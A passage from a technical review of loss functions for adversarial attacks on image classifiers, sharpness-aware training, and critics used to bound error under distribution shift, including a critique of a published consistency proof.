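The range of cross-entropy values that can occur with both right and wrong predictions widens with the number of classes. A correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least $1/K$, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 therefore guarantees an error and one below 0.69 rules it out, but values in between are ambiguous. With a thousand classes, the ambiguous range extends to 6.9. The margin has no ambiguous range, because zero separates right predictions from wrong ones. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out this property for margin-based losses in general.

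Robey and colleagues conclude that an attacker should maximise a lower bound. For a single input this condition is stricter than necessary. The hinge loss is an upper bound too, yet it equals 0 for A and 1.20 for B, so it ranks them correctly. The difference is that the hinge loss depends only on the margin and never falls as the margin rises, whereas cross-entropy adds up the contributions of all the wrong classes:

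$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

With only two classes, the sum has one term, so cross-entropy rises and falls with the margin. If a two-sample test uses a frozen binary classifier, an attacker therefore loses nothing by using cross-entropy instead of the margin, though the gradient can still vanish for numerical reasons.

Upper bounds have a weakness for the defender as well. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) studied two-class models trained against the worst perturbation of each input. They proved that a convex loss that never rises as the classifier becomes more right is not calibrated for a broad range of model classes, including one-layer ReLU networks. Calibration is a pointwise counterpart of consistency, so minimising such a loss need not lead to the lowest error under attack. Frank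 and Niles-Weed (2023) characterised all the consistent losses in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* and found far fewer than in ordinary classification. In these two-class problems, maximising the attacker's smooth loss finds the right perturbation, so the failure comes from the defender's minimisation. The bound still holds for the model the defender ends up with, but a better model may exist.

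### One margin problem for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues give the two players different objectives, which is why they call the game non-zero-sum. The defender minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs. The attacker chooses a perturbation $\eta$ and a wrong class $j$ to maximise

$$M_j(x+\eta) = z_j(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta), \qquad \|\eta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The margin is the largest $M_j$ over the wrong classes. It has kinks where the class with the largest $M_j$ changes, but each $M_j$ is smooth wherever the network is. Since the maximisations over classes and perturbations can be done in either order, the attacker can maximise $M_j$ separately for each of the $K-1$ wrong classes and keep the perturbation that gives the largest value.

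This solves the original problem exactly. Let $V$ be the largest value of $M_j$ over all wrong classes and all permitted perturbations. If $V > 0$, some wrong class outscores the correct one at the maximising perturbation, so the zero-one loss there is 1, its highest possible value. If $V < 0$, every wrong class scores below the correct one under every permitted perturbation, so the zero-one loss is always 0 and all permitted perturbations are equally good. In both cases, the perturbation that maximises the margin also maximises the zero-one loss. A relaxation would instead solve a nearby problem, whose solution might not maximise the zero-one loss. The converse is false, since many perturbations can cause an error without maximising the margin, but an attacker needs only one perturbation that causes an error.

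In a three-class example from Robey and colleagues, cross-entropy fails even when the attacker finds its true maximum. The logits are linear in a two-dimensional input, $z = (-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, and the input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class. The attacker may move it by a distance of up to 0.8. Moving left favours the second class and moving right favours the third, so the two effects cancel under cross-entropy. The best perturbation for cross-entropy goes straight up to $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and the model still classifies the input correctly. The margin attack on the third class moves diagonally and reaches logits of about $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, which is an error. The cross-entropy is 0.97 at the correctly classified point and only 0.92 at the misclassified one.

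The same approach works for a frozen critic in the attack on the error bound, where the attacker wants the critic to repeat the reference model's errors. If $u$ and $v$ are the logits of the two models, the attacker can maximise, for each wrong class $j$,

$$G_j(x') = \min\Big\{\, u_j - \max_{k \ne j} u_k,\;\; v_j - \max_{k \ne j} v_k \Big\},$$

which is positive exactly when both models predict $j$. If no $G_j$ can be made positive, the attacker still has to keep the critic from disagreeing where the reference model is right.

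The objective is exact, but the search for its maximum may not be. For a linear model, each $M_j$ is linear in the perturbation and has a closed-form maximum over the ball. For a deep network, $M_j$ can have many local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at one with a negative value even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the ball. A positive margin therefore proves that the attack worked, but a negative one does not rule out an adversarial example.

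### Tests of the per-class attack

Robey and colleagues call their algorithm BETA, for "best targeted attack". It starts from a random permitted perturbation for each wrong class, takes projected gradient steps on each $M_j$, then picks the class with the largest margin. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

The main comparison used nine of the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. BETA ran for 30 steps from one starting point, with a standard optimiser. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's ensemble of four attacks, ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. The models' accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack. The strongest model scored 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was on average 5.11 times faster.

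These results show that a simple attack on the margin can nearly match an elaborate ensemble. They are weaker evidence that the margin beats other losses, because one of AutoAttack's components, APGD-T, also attacks wrong classes one at a time with a margin-type loss. APGD-T run on its own for 30 steps did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine models and matched it on the ninth.

Robey and colleagues also attacked smaller networks with projected gradient descent on cross-entropy. On the best checkpoint of a network they had trained against such attacks, 40 steps of the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 45.91%, and ten steps of BETA reduced it to 43.64%. The comparison favours BETA somewhat, because ten steps for each of nine classes require 90 gradients per image. On the last checkpoint of the same run, the cross-entropy attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 39.45%, compared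 with 40.21% for BETA. An exact objective therefore does not guarantee a stronger attack when the search is local.

Using BETA during training reduced robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. Under a ten-step cross-entropy attack, the accuracy of a network trained with standard adversarial training fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at its last. The accuracy of a network trained with ten-step BETA fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. The two methods were about equally robust at their best checkpoints, so BETA helped mainly by limiting the later decline.

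Robey (2024) repeats these experiments in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* and is more open about how much computation the method needs. The method computes a perturbation for every wrong class and discards all but one, so a problem with a thousand classes needs 999 searches per image. Robey also lists open problems: whether and how fast BETA converges, how much data the training method needs, and whether the formulation extends to distribution shifts such as those in domain adaptation.

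### Losses that go flat where the attack starts

Losses designed for training often flatten once the model is confidently right, because little remains to be corrected. An attacker usually starts at exactly these inputs. The hinge loss has no slope at all when $m < -1$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_{x'}\big(-\log p_y\big) = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \,\nabla_{x'}(z_j - z_y),$$

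so each wrong class contributes in proportion to its probability. When the model is very confident, all these probabilities are tiny.

The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so it works with small gradients but fails when the computer rounds them to zero. Yu and Xu found that $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits, rounds to zero once $\Delta$ exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single and 744 in double. The measured accuracy under attack then equals the ordinary accuracy.

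Yu and Xu divide the logits by $\Delta$ before applying cross-entropy:

$$L(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T \approx 1,$$

treating $\Delta$ as a constant when they differentiate. The gap between the top two scaled logits is then always $T$, however confident the model. An older remedy, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 therefore leaves it unchanged.

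They compared the losses in 100-step attacks on many published defences. The table gives the accuracy of four of these defences on CIFAR-10 under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column gives the lowest accuracy the leaderboard lists for each defence, obtained with attack ensembles that run for at least 4,900 iterations.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | Leaderboard |
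|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Robustness library | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 49.84 | 49.25 |

The first row is a clear case of underflow. This model has an ordinary accuracy of 81.30% and logit gaps in the thousands, and an attack with plain cross-entropy makes it look almost perfectly robust. The margin loss uses no exponentials and does as well as the rescaled loss.

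Underflow cannot explain the other improvements, on hypersphere embedding and TRADES, because the gaps there stay below 10. Yu and Xu attribute them to rounding errors, which they argue become more harmful as an input nears the decision boundary. In failed cross-entropy attacks on the TRADES model, the score gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrank almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed there. With the rescaled loss, it crossed zero.

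One of their own experiments makes rounding a doubtful explanation. The TRADES model's accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy attacks was nearly the same in half, single and double precision, although double precision carries 29 more binary digits than single. If rounding were the main cause, the extra precision should have made the attacks stronger. Dividing by $\Delta$ also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, which may account for part of the improvement. In the seven-class example, the rescaled loss is 1.17 for A and 1.31 for B, so it corrects the ranking even though no rounding is involved.

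The last row of the table shows that the plain margin was a weaker attack than cross-entropy on this model, even though its maximum is the right one. Yu and Xu attribute this to the logits that the margin ignores. When they varied the number of logits contributing to the gradient on the TRADES model, attacks that used more logits were stronger. The margin follows whichever wrong class is currently closest, which may not be the easiest one to reach within the budget. The per-class attack avoids this by trying every wrong class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a compromise, the margin between probabilities instead of logits. It has the same sign as the ordinary margin, but every logit affects it through the softmax denominator.

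In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed $T$ with a value recomputed at every step. While the model still classifies the input correctly, they choose $T$ to maximise the factor that multiplies the gradient of the margin. For two classes this factor is proportional to $T/(1+e^T)$, which peaks at $T \approx 1.28$, not far from the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had found by experiment. The improvement was small, at most 0.19 percentage points under the $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, and the new loss did slightly worse on two ImageNet models.

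Some large errors also remained even with better scaling. On a model trained with a method called MMA, the 2025 version reduced accuracy to 47.05%, while the leaderboard's ensemble reduced it to 39.76%. Relying on the rescaled loss alone would have overstated this model's robustness by more than seven percentage points.

### A lower bound for the maximising player

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) offers a second test of the idea that the two players need different losses. It trains a network towards weights that can be changed slightly with little harm. Each step finds a small weight change that raises the loss, then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at the changed ones. The maximising player alters the network's weights instead of its inputs. In the original method, both players use cross-entropy.

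Xie, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation*, keep cross-entropy for the minimising player and give the maximising player a lower bound. They call the result BiSAM. Writing $F_j = z_j - z_y$, they choose a smooth function $\phi$ that lies below the step from 0 to 1, and use

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{error}] \;\ge\; \max_j \phi(F_j) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mu}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mu\phi(F_j)} - \frac{\log K}{\mu}.$$

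The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation of the maximum, and the parameter $\mu$ controls how close the approximation is. Robey and colleagues suggest a similar smoothing in an appendix and describe it as a lower bound. However, the logarithm of the sum is never smaller than the maximum, so it becomes a lower bound only after the last term is subtracted.

For $\phi$ they tried two functions. The first, $\tanh(\alpha F)$, flattens at both ends. The second is

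$$\phi(F) = 1 - \log\big(1 + e^{\gamma - F}\big), \qquad \gamma = \log(e-1),$$

which flattens only when $F$ is large and positive. There the network already errs and the maximising player has nothing more to do. When the network is confidently right, the slope is close to 1. This is the reverse of cross-entropy, and it suits an attacker for the same reason that cross-entropy suits a defender.

The most direct evidence for the idea is that BiSAM's weight changes caused more errors than SAM's in a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-10. The effect on final accuracy was small but fairly consistent. Averaged over five networks, test accuracy rose from 95.78% with SAM to 95.88% with BiSAM's second function on CIFAR-10, and from 78.52% to 78.78% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it rose from 75.83% to 75.96%, less than the variation between runs. When Xie, Latorre and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training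 labels with random ones, accuracy rose from 44.68% to 50.00%, but with 40% replaced, SAM did slightly better.

The lower bound itself is less clearly the source of these gains, because the smoothing brings back the sum over classes that made cross-entropy give the wrong perturbation the higher loss. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments used $\mu = 1$ for the second function. At that setting, the smoothed loss in the seven-class example, before subtracting the constant, is 1.12 for A and 0.76 for B, so maximising it still selects A, the perturbation that causes no error. The $\tanh$ version, with $\mu = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, also gives A the higher loss. Raising $\mu$ to 2 for the second function would reverse the order, with 0.27 for A and 0.41 for B.

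A bounded loss has an advantage when one change, such as a change to the weights, affects many predictions at once. Suppose two inputs have margins of 2 and $-1$, so the network misclassifies only the first. One change raises the first margin to 10 and leaves the second alone, so the network still makes one error. Another change brings both margins to 0.5, which makes two errors. The sum of the margins is 9 after the first change and 1 after the second, and cross-entropy is also higher after the first. The sum of $\tanh(m)$ is 0.24 after the first and 0.92 after the second, so of these three losses, only the bounded one leads an attacker who maximises it to the change that causes more errors.

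The margin attack is therefore exact only if each input has its own perturbation. An attacker who alters a re-solved critic's training data faces a different problem, because moving one training point can change the critic's labels on many others.

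## Smooth losses for training the critic

An evaluator searching for the best critic has the same problem as the attacker, because the disagreement discrepancy is a count and has no useful gradient. Evaluators therefore usually train the critic with two smooth losses, one for agreement with the reference model on source data and one for disagreement with it on target data. A poor choice of loss is harder to notice here than in an attack on a classifier, because the evaluator does not know the maximum discrepancy.

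Let $y$ be the reference model's label for an input and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the critic's logits. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and $q = p_y$ is the probability of the reference label. The methods below all use cross-entropy, $-\log q$, on source data but differ in the loss they use on target data.

### Losses for disagreement

The simplest idea is to reverse the sign and minimise $\log q$. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka did this in 2020, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that it produced much lower discrepancies than other losses. $\log q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so a critic can keep lowering its average loss by becoming more certain on points where it already disagrees, while still agreeing everywhere else.

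Rosenfeld and Garg instead compare the reference logit with the average of the other logits:

$$\ell_{\text{RG}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne y} s_c\Big)\Big).$$

This loss is convex in the logits. Their definition divides it by $\log 2$, which makes it at least 1 whenever the critic agrees, so it is an upper bound on the number of agreements.

They also divide the source cross-entropy by $\log K$ and state that 1 minus the sum of the two losses is a lower bound on the discrepancy, but this can fail with more than two classes. If a ten-class critic gives the reference label a probability of 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it disagrees with the reference label, so its zero-one loss is 1, but its scaled cross-entropy is only 0.35. Dividing by $\log 2$ instead would make the lower bound hold. The mistake does not affect the error bound, which uses the actual count of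 disagreements on held-out data.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) developed a test for harmful changes in a model's input data. Their disagreement loss, as Marchant and colleagues give it, is the average cross-entropy over all the labels that the critic could give instead:

$$\ell_{\text{GLK}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne y} \log p_c .$$

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on $q$:

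$$\ell_{\text{new}} = -\log(1-q).$$

It mirrors the source loss, since one is lowest at $q = 1$ and the other at $q = 0$. Like the zero-one loss, it does not specify which other class the critic should choose.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) used this formula earlier. It trains a second model to fit labelled source data and to disagree with a first model on unlabelled data from elsewhere, so that the two models learn to use different features. For two classes, the disagreement term is the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn independently from the two models' outputs differ. For more classes, one version groups all labels other than the first model's prediction into a single alternative. If the first model's output is a definite label, the term is exactly $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the second model assigns to that label.

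Rosenfeld and Garg had already tested this loss in 2023, in the equivalent form $\log\big(1 + e^{s_y}/\sum_{c\ne y} e^{s_c}\big)$. They objected that it is neither convex nor an upper bound on agreement. The second objection matters for consistency because a critic can agree with the reference model while $q$ is well below one half.

All three losses are identical for two classes. With three or more classes, any difference between them comes from how the critic divides probability among the other classes.

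### What consistency requires

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of critics whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the discrepancy approaches its maximum. Marchant and colleagues study Bayes consistency, which requires this for every pair of source and target distributions and lets the critic be any function of the input.

A critic that can be any function can choose its output at each input separately, so the question can be settled one input at a time. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the densities of source and target data at an input, and let $r = p_S/p_T$. Disagreeing there adds $p_T$ to the discrepancy through the target term and subtracts $p_S$ through the source term. The best critic therefore disagrees wherever $r < 1$ and agrees wherever $r > 1$. The surrogate at the same input, divided by $p_T$, is

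$$-r \log q + \ell_{\text{dis}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{dis}}$ is one of the three disagreement losses. For the surrogate to be consistent, the outputs that minimise it must also change from disagreement to agreement at $r = 1$.

Some methods give the target term a weight $\alpha$, and the argument then holds with $r = p_S/(\alpha p_T)$. For the error bound, $\alpha$ is 1. Ginsberg and colleagues used a weight of about 1 divided by the number of source samples. Pagliardini and colleagues used values between one millionth and 1, depending on the data set and the model. They needed smaller values for larger networks, because these can more easily disagree on the unlabelled data without using different features on the source data.

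### Ten classes at a density ratio of 0.8

Suppose there are ten classes, source and target samples of equal size, and a region with eight source points for every ten target points, so that $r = 0.8$. A critic that disagrees throughout the region gains ten target points for every eight source points it loses, so it should disagree there.

Ginsberg and colleagues' surrogate is a cross-entropy against fixed weights, with $r$ on the reference label and a total of 1 shared equally among the other nine classes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so at $r = 0.8$ the reference label gets probability $q = 0.8/1.8 = 0.444$ and each other class gets 0.062. The reference label has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with it. The same happens whenever $r$ is above $1/9$, because each other class has a weight of only $1/9$.

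When a critic's ten logits are all equal, raising the reference logit lowers the source term at a rate of $0.9r$ and raises Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss at a rate of $0.5$. Since the surrogate is convex, its minimum lies on the side of agreement whenever $0.9r > 0.5$, or $r > 10/18 \approx 0.56$. At $r = 0.8$, the best output gives the reference label 0.177 and every other class 0.091, so this critic also agrees with the reference label.

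| Objective at $r = 0.8$ | Best probability for the reference label | Other nine classes | Label | Agrees above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True discrepancy | – | – | disagrees | $r = 1$ |
| $\ell_{\text{RG}}$ | 0.177 | 0.091 each | agrees | $r = 0.56$ |
| $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ | 0.444 | 0.062 each | agrees | $r = 0.11$ |
| $\ell_{\text{new}}$ | 0.444 | 0.556 in total, shared in any way | either | no fixed point |

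For $K$ classes, the two older losses switch at $K/(2K-2)$ and $1/(K-1)$. As $K$ grows, the first threshold approaches one half and the second approaches zero, so the range of ratios that give the wrong answer widens.

### The inconsistency theorem

Marchant and colleagues formalise this mismatch in a theorem. Suppose there is a positive probability that an input's ratio lies between $\lambda + \delta$ and $1 - \delta$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold of the loss in question and $\delta$ is a small positive margin. Then a critic can minimise the surrogate perfectly and still fall short of the maximum discrepancy by a fixed amount. Therefore, neither surrogate is Bayes consistent for more than two classes.

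Suppose region A contains 40% of the source data and 50% of the target data, a source-to-target ratio of 0.8. Region B contains the remaining 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. The best critic disagrees only in A and reaches a discrepancy of $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. Critics that minimise either of the older surrogates agree in both regions, so their discrepancy is 0. More data and longer training would not close this gap, and an error bound that uses such a critic is ten percentage points too low.

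The shortfall is at least $\delta$ times the share of target data in the affected region, which here is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The published theorem has a larger constant because it omits the region's share. That constant would put the shortfall in this example at 0.45 or more, which is impossible because the maximum discrepancy is 0.1 and the critic's is 0. The conclusion that the losses are inconsistent does not depend on the constant.

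These mistakes occur where source and target data overlap and the target is somewhat denser. Mishra and Liu deliberately discourage disagreement in regions of overlap. An inconsistent surrogate happens to have a similar effect, which may be one reason the original bounds held so often even though the critics were not the best available.

### The older losses have the wrong weight

Changing the weight of the disagreement loss can repair both older surrogates. If $\ell_{\text{RG}}$ has weight $w$, the critic with equal logits is at the switching point when $r(K-1)/K = w/2$. Setting $r = 1$ gives $w = 2(K-1)/K$, which is 1.8 for ten classes. With that weight, the minimising critic disagrees for every $r < 1$ and agrees for every $r > 1$, and the surrogate is still convex.

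| Version of $\ell_{\text{RG}}$ with ten classes | Weight relative to source cross-entropy | Critic agrees above |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss scaled, as in the theorem | 1 | $r = 0.56$ |
| Disagreement loss divided by $\log 2$ | 1.44 | $r = 0.80$ |
| Corrected weight | 1.80 | $r = 1$ |
| Source loss also divided by $\log K$ | 3.32 | $r = 1.85$ |

The last row is the version Rosenfeld and Garg first derived. Its critic disagrees too often, even in regions with 1.8 source points per target point. They report that dropping the division by $\log K$ often led to higher discrepancy. This may be because the remaining division by $\log 2$ leaves a threshold of 0.80, which is much closer to 1.

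The correct weight for $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ is $K - 1$, which sums the terms for the other classes instead of averaging them. At $r = 0.8$, the reference label then gets $0.8/9.8 = 0.082$ and each other class gets 0.102, so the critic disagrees with the reference label, as it should.

Marchant and colleagues show that the two losses are inconsistent when used with the weights they analyse, but these calculations suggest that the form of the losses is sound. They do not test the corrected weights in their experiments.

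### Why the new loss is not consistent either

Marchant and colleagues also state that cross-entropy paired with $-\log(1-q)$ is Bayes consistent for any number of classes. This can be checked at a single input. The surrogate is

$$-r\log q - \log(1-q),$$

and its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $r/q = 1/(1-q)$, so the minimum is at $q = r/(1+r)$. At $r = 0.8$ this is 0.444. The other nine classes share the remaining 0.556, and since the surrogate depends only on $q$, any division among them is equally good.

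| Output at $r = 0.8$ | Reference label | Highest other class | Surrogate loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one other class | 0.444 | 0.556 | 1.237 | disagrees |
| Spread over all nine | 0.444 | 0.062 | 1.237 | agrees |

Both outputs minimise the surrogate exactly, but only the first maximises the discrepancy. In the example with two regions, a critic that always spreads the remaining probability equally has the lowest possible surrogate loss but a discrepancy of 0 instead of 0.1. A sequence that repeats this critic satisfies the premise of consistency but violates its conclusion.

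The spread output is also the one that minimises Ginsberg and colleagues' surrogate, so every critic that is optimal under their loss is optimal under the new one. If having this minimiser makes their surrogate inconsistent, according to the theorem, the new surrogate must be inconsistent too.

The error is in Lemma 19, under which every critic with the wrong label has a surrogate loss strictly above the minimum. When $r < 1$, the wrong critics are those that give the reference label the highest probability, but the proof minimises the loss only over critics that give it probability $q > \tfrac12$. These conditions are the same for two classes, but with ten classes the reference label can have the highest probability at any value above 0.1. At $r = 0.8$, the lemma implies that every agreeing critic has a loss at least 0.011 above the minimum, but the spread critic's loss is exactly the minimum.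 An earlier appendix includes the observation that the remaining probability can be distributed arbitrarily, but makes the same error of concluding that the critic must disagree.

This is the proof in the 5 December 2025 version. Marchant and colleagues' paper is also listed as a poster at ICLR 2026.

The surrogate is consistent for two classes, but only part of this result holds for more. A ratio above 1 still makes $q$ larger than one half, so the critic correctly agrees. A ratio below $1/(K-1)$ makes $q$ smaller than $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability and the critic correctly disagrees. Between these limits (0.11 and 1 for ten classes), the outcome depends on how the critic divides the remaining probability. The new loss can give the right answer throughout this range, whereas $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ cannot, and $\ell_{\text{RG}}$ cannot when the ratio is above 0.56.

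Reweighting does not help here. If the weight were large enough to force disagreement just below $r = 1$, then just above $r = 1$ the reference label's probability would be only slightly more than $1/K$, and a single other class could overtake it. Replacing the sum over the other classes with the largest of them works. The resulting loss, $\log\big(1 + \exp(s_y - \max_{c \ne y} s_c)\big)$, has its minimum at the concentrated output when paired with ordinary cross-entropy. At $r = 0.8$, the surrogate value is 1.237 for that output and 2.753 for the spread one. The loss is not convex, and neither Marchant and colleagues nor Rosenfeld and Garg tested it.

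### What gradient descent does with the tie

When many outputs minimise a loss, the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the path. On a target point, the gradient step for $-\log(1-q)$ raises each other logit in proportion to

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,p_c .$$

With the new loss, the logit of the strongest alternative class rises fastest, which tends to concentrate the probability on that class. With $\ell_{\text{RG}}$, all the other logits rise by the same amount. With $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$, the probability of every other class moves towards $1/(K-1)$, which spreads the probability out. This difference could help the new loss find disagreeing critics in practice, even though its minimum does not guarantee them.

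The starting point can also prevent this. If all ten probabilities start equal and the critic can adjust each input separately, the nine other classes receive identical updates and never separate. At $r = 0.8$, gradient descent then ends at the spread output and the critic agrees. Real critics start from random weights and share them across many inputs, so an exact tie is unlikely, but the loss itself does not rule out a near tie.

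### How much consistency would guarantee

Even a correct proof of Bayes consistency would have little relevance to the critics used for the error bound. The proof assumes that the critic can be any function, but the bound is informative only because evaluators restrict the critic, usually to a linear function of the reference model's logits.

When critics are restricted to a class, the relevant property is that they approach the best discrepancy within that class. Marchant and colleagues set this stronger property aside because existing analyses cover linear models and one-layer networks, not the deep networks now in use. In their experiments, the reference models are deep networks but most of the critics are linear, so work on linear classes could be more relevant to the error bound than they suggest.

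The pointwise calculation still gives some guidance. A critic that receives only ten logits cannot separate source and target images with the same logits, so the relevant density ratio is the one in logit space. Two sets of images that never overlap as pixels may overlap substantially in that space. Ratios between 0.11 and 1 are likely to occur there, along with the errors described above. The pointwise calculation does not account for the fact that a linear critic must also give similar outputs for nearby logits.

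### Consistency when the classifier itself is under attack

A stronger negative result holds for a related problem, the adversarial training of ordinary classifiers, where no convex loss of the margin is consistent, even for two classes.

Suppose all inputs are close enough that the attacker can move any one of them to any other, and that both labels are equally likely everywhere. Let a classifier predict by the sign of its score. A classifier whose sign is the same everywhere errs half the time. If the sign varies, the attacker can always move an input to a place with the wrong sign, so the classifier errs every time. Now train with a convex loss $\phi$ that never rises as the score becomes more right. If $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest scores, the loss under attack is

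$$\tfrac12\phi(a) + \tfrac12\phi(-b) \;\ge\; \phi\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\right) \;\ge\; \phi(0).$$

The first step uses convexity and the second uses $a \le b$. A score of zero everywhere reaches this minimum. A sequence of classifiers can also approach the minimum loss while their error rate under attack stays at 100%, although 50% is possible. The first classifier's scores alternate between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the second's between $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, and so on.

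Frank and Niles-Weed show that a loss $\phi$ is consistent under attack exactly when some score $t$ satisfies $\tfrac12\phi(t) + \tfrac12\phi(-t) < \phi(0)$. This means that when the two labels are equally likely, a score of $t$ or $-t$ gives a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss satisfies this condition. A loss that equals 1 for every negative score and falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1 does, since at $t = 1$ the left side is one half and the right side is 1.

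Researchers have also disagreed about whether it is enough to check a loss one input at a time. This check establishes calibration, which leads to consistency in ordinary classification because the total loss is an average of separate contributions. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama claimed in 2020 that the same holds under attack. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues showed that it does not, because the loss at one input depends on the scores at all the inputs the attacker can reach, so the contributions are no longer separate. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss is consistent for the model classes they studied. Frank and Niles-Weed reach a more favourable result because they allow every function as a classifier.

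The impossibility result does not apply to the critic. The data stay fixed while the evaluator trains the critic, so each input contributes separately and a pointwise check is enough. The logistic loss passes this check for two classes, and the reweighted versions of the older losses pass it for more classes and are convex. The proof for the new loss fails at the pointwise check itself, which is a simpler error than the one in the dispute over calibration. In both errors, the minimum of the surrogate fixes a quantity that does not determine the label, either a score near zero or the probability of one class among ten.

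### Experiments on error bounds

Marchant and colleagues compared the new loss with Rosenfeld and Garg's on the same eleven image benchmarks, using the original code. The target data in this comparison contained only natural shifts and standard image corruptions, although they also ran attacks separately. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two losses were equally good. A one-sided signed-rank test gave a $p$-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-11}$. This overstates the certainty because many of the combinations share a data set or a trained model and so are not independent, but the direction of the result is still clear.

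A larger discrepancy raises the error bound, and the bounds fell below the true error less often. Many of these failures involved models trained to hide whether an input comes from the source or the target, the case in which Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted trouble. Among these models, the number of failures fell from 13 to 6.

Marchant and colleagues also checked a different kind of calibration, whether the bounds fail as often as the chosen probability $\delta$ allows. The new loss came closer to the correct rate for most values of $\delta$. For small values, bounds from both losses failed more often than they should. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below $\delta$, but their plot leaves out the models trained to hide the origin of their inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

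The comparison also conflicts with an earlier one. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg tested the same two functions with identical hyperparameters and random seeds, and their own loss gave slightly higher discrepancies on average (paired tests, $p = 0.024$ on the training data and $p = 0.009$ on the test data). They noticed that $-\log(1-q)$ reached very high values on some shifts and suggested that it might suit a particular kind of shift.

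Marchant and colleagues present the function as new and do not discuss this result. Rounding is one possible cause of the conflict. When a critic starts out agreeing confidently on target data, $q$ is close to 1, and a computer may round $1-q$ to zero before taking the logarithm. Marchant and colleagues avoid this by computing the losses directly from logarithms. The relative weights of the two losses could also matter if they differed, given how far they move the switching point. Comparing the new loss with the older losses at corrected weights would show whether it performs better because of its form or because the older losses had the wrong weight.

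### Experiments on detecting harmful shifts

The second test uses Ginsberg and colleagues' method for detecting when new data have become harmful to a deployed model. The method trains a critic to disagree with the model on a small unlabelled sample. If the critic disagrees much more often than it would on a sample of the original data, the method raises an alarm.

Marchant and colleagues applied it to the UCI Heart Disease data, a public set of patient records, with critics built from decision trees using the XGBoost library. Ginsberg and colleagues had predicted only whether disease was present, which makes the losses identical, so Marchant and colleagues restored the original five levels of severity. They repeated each experiment 500 times and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the test gives a shifted sample a higher score than an unshifted one. An AUC of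 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Unlabelled samples | AUC with $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ | AUC with $\ell_{\text{new}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap at any sample size. The advantage is largest with ten samples and almost disappears with fifty, where critics trained with either loss detect nearly every shift.

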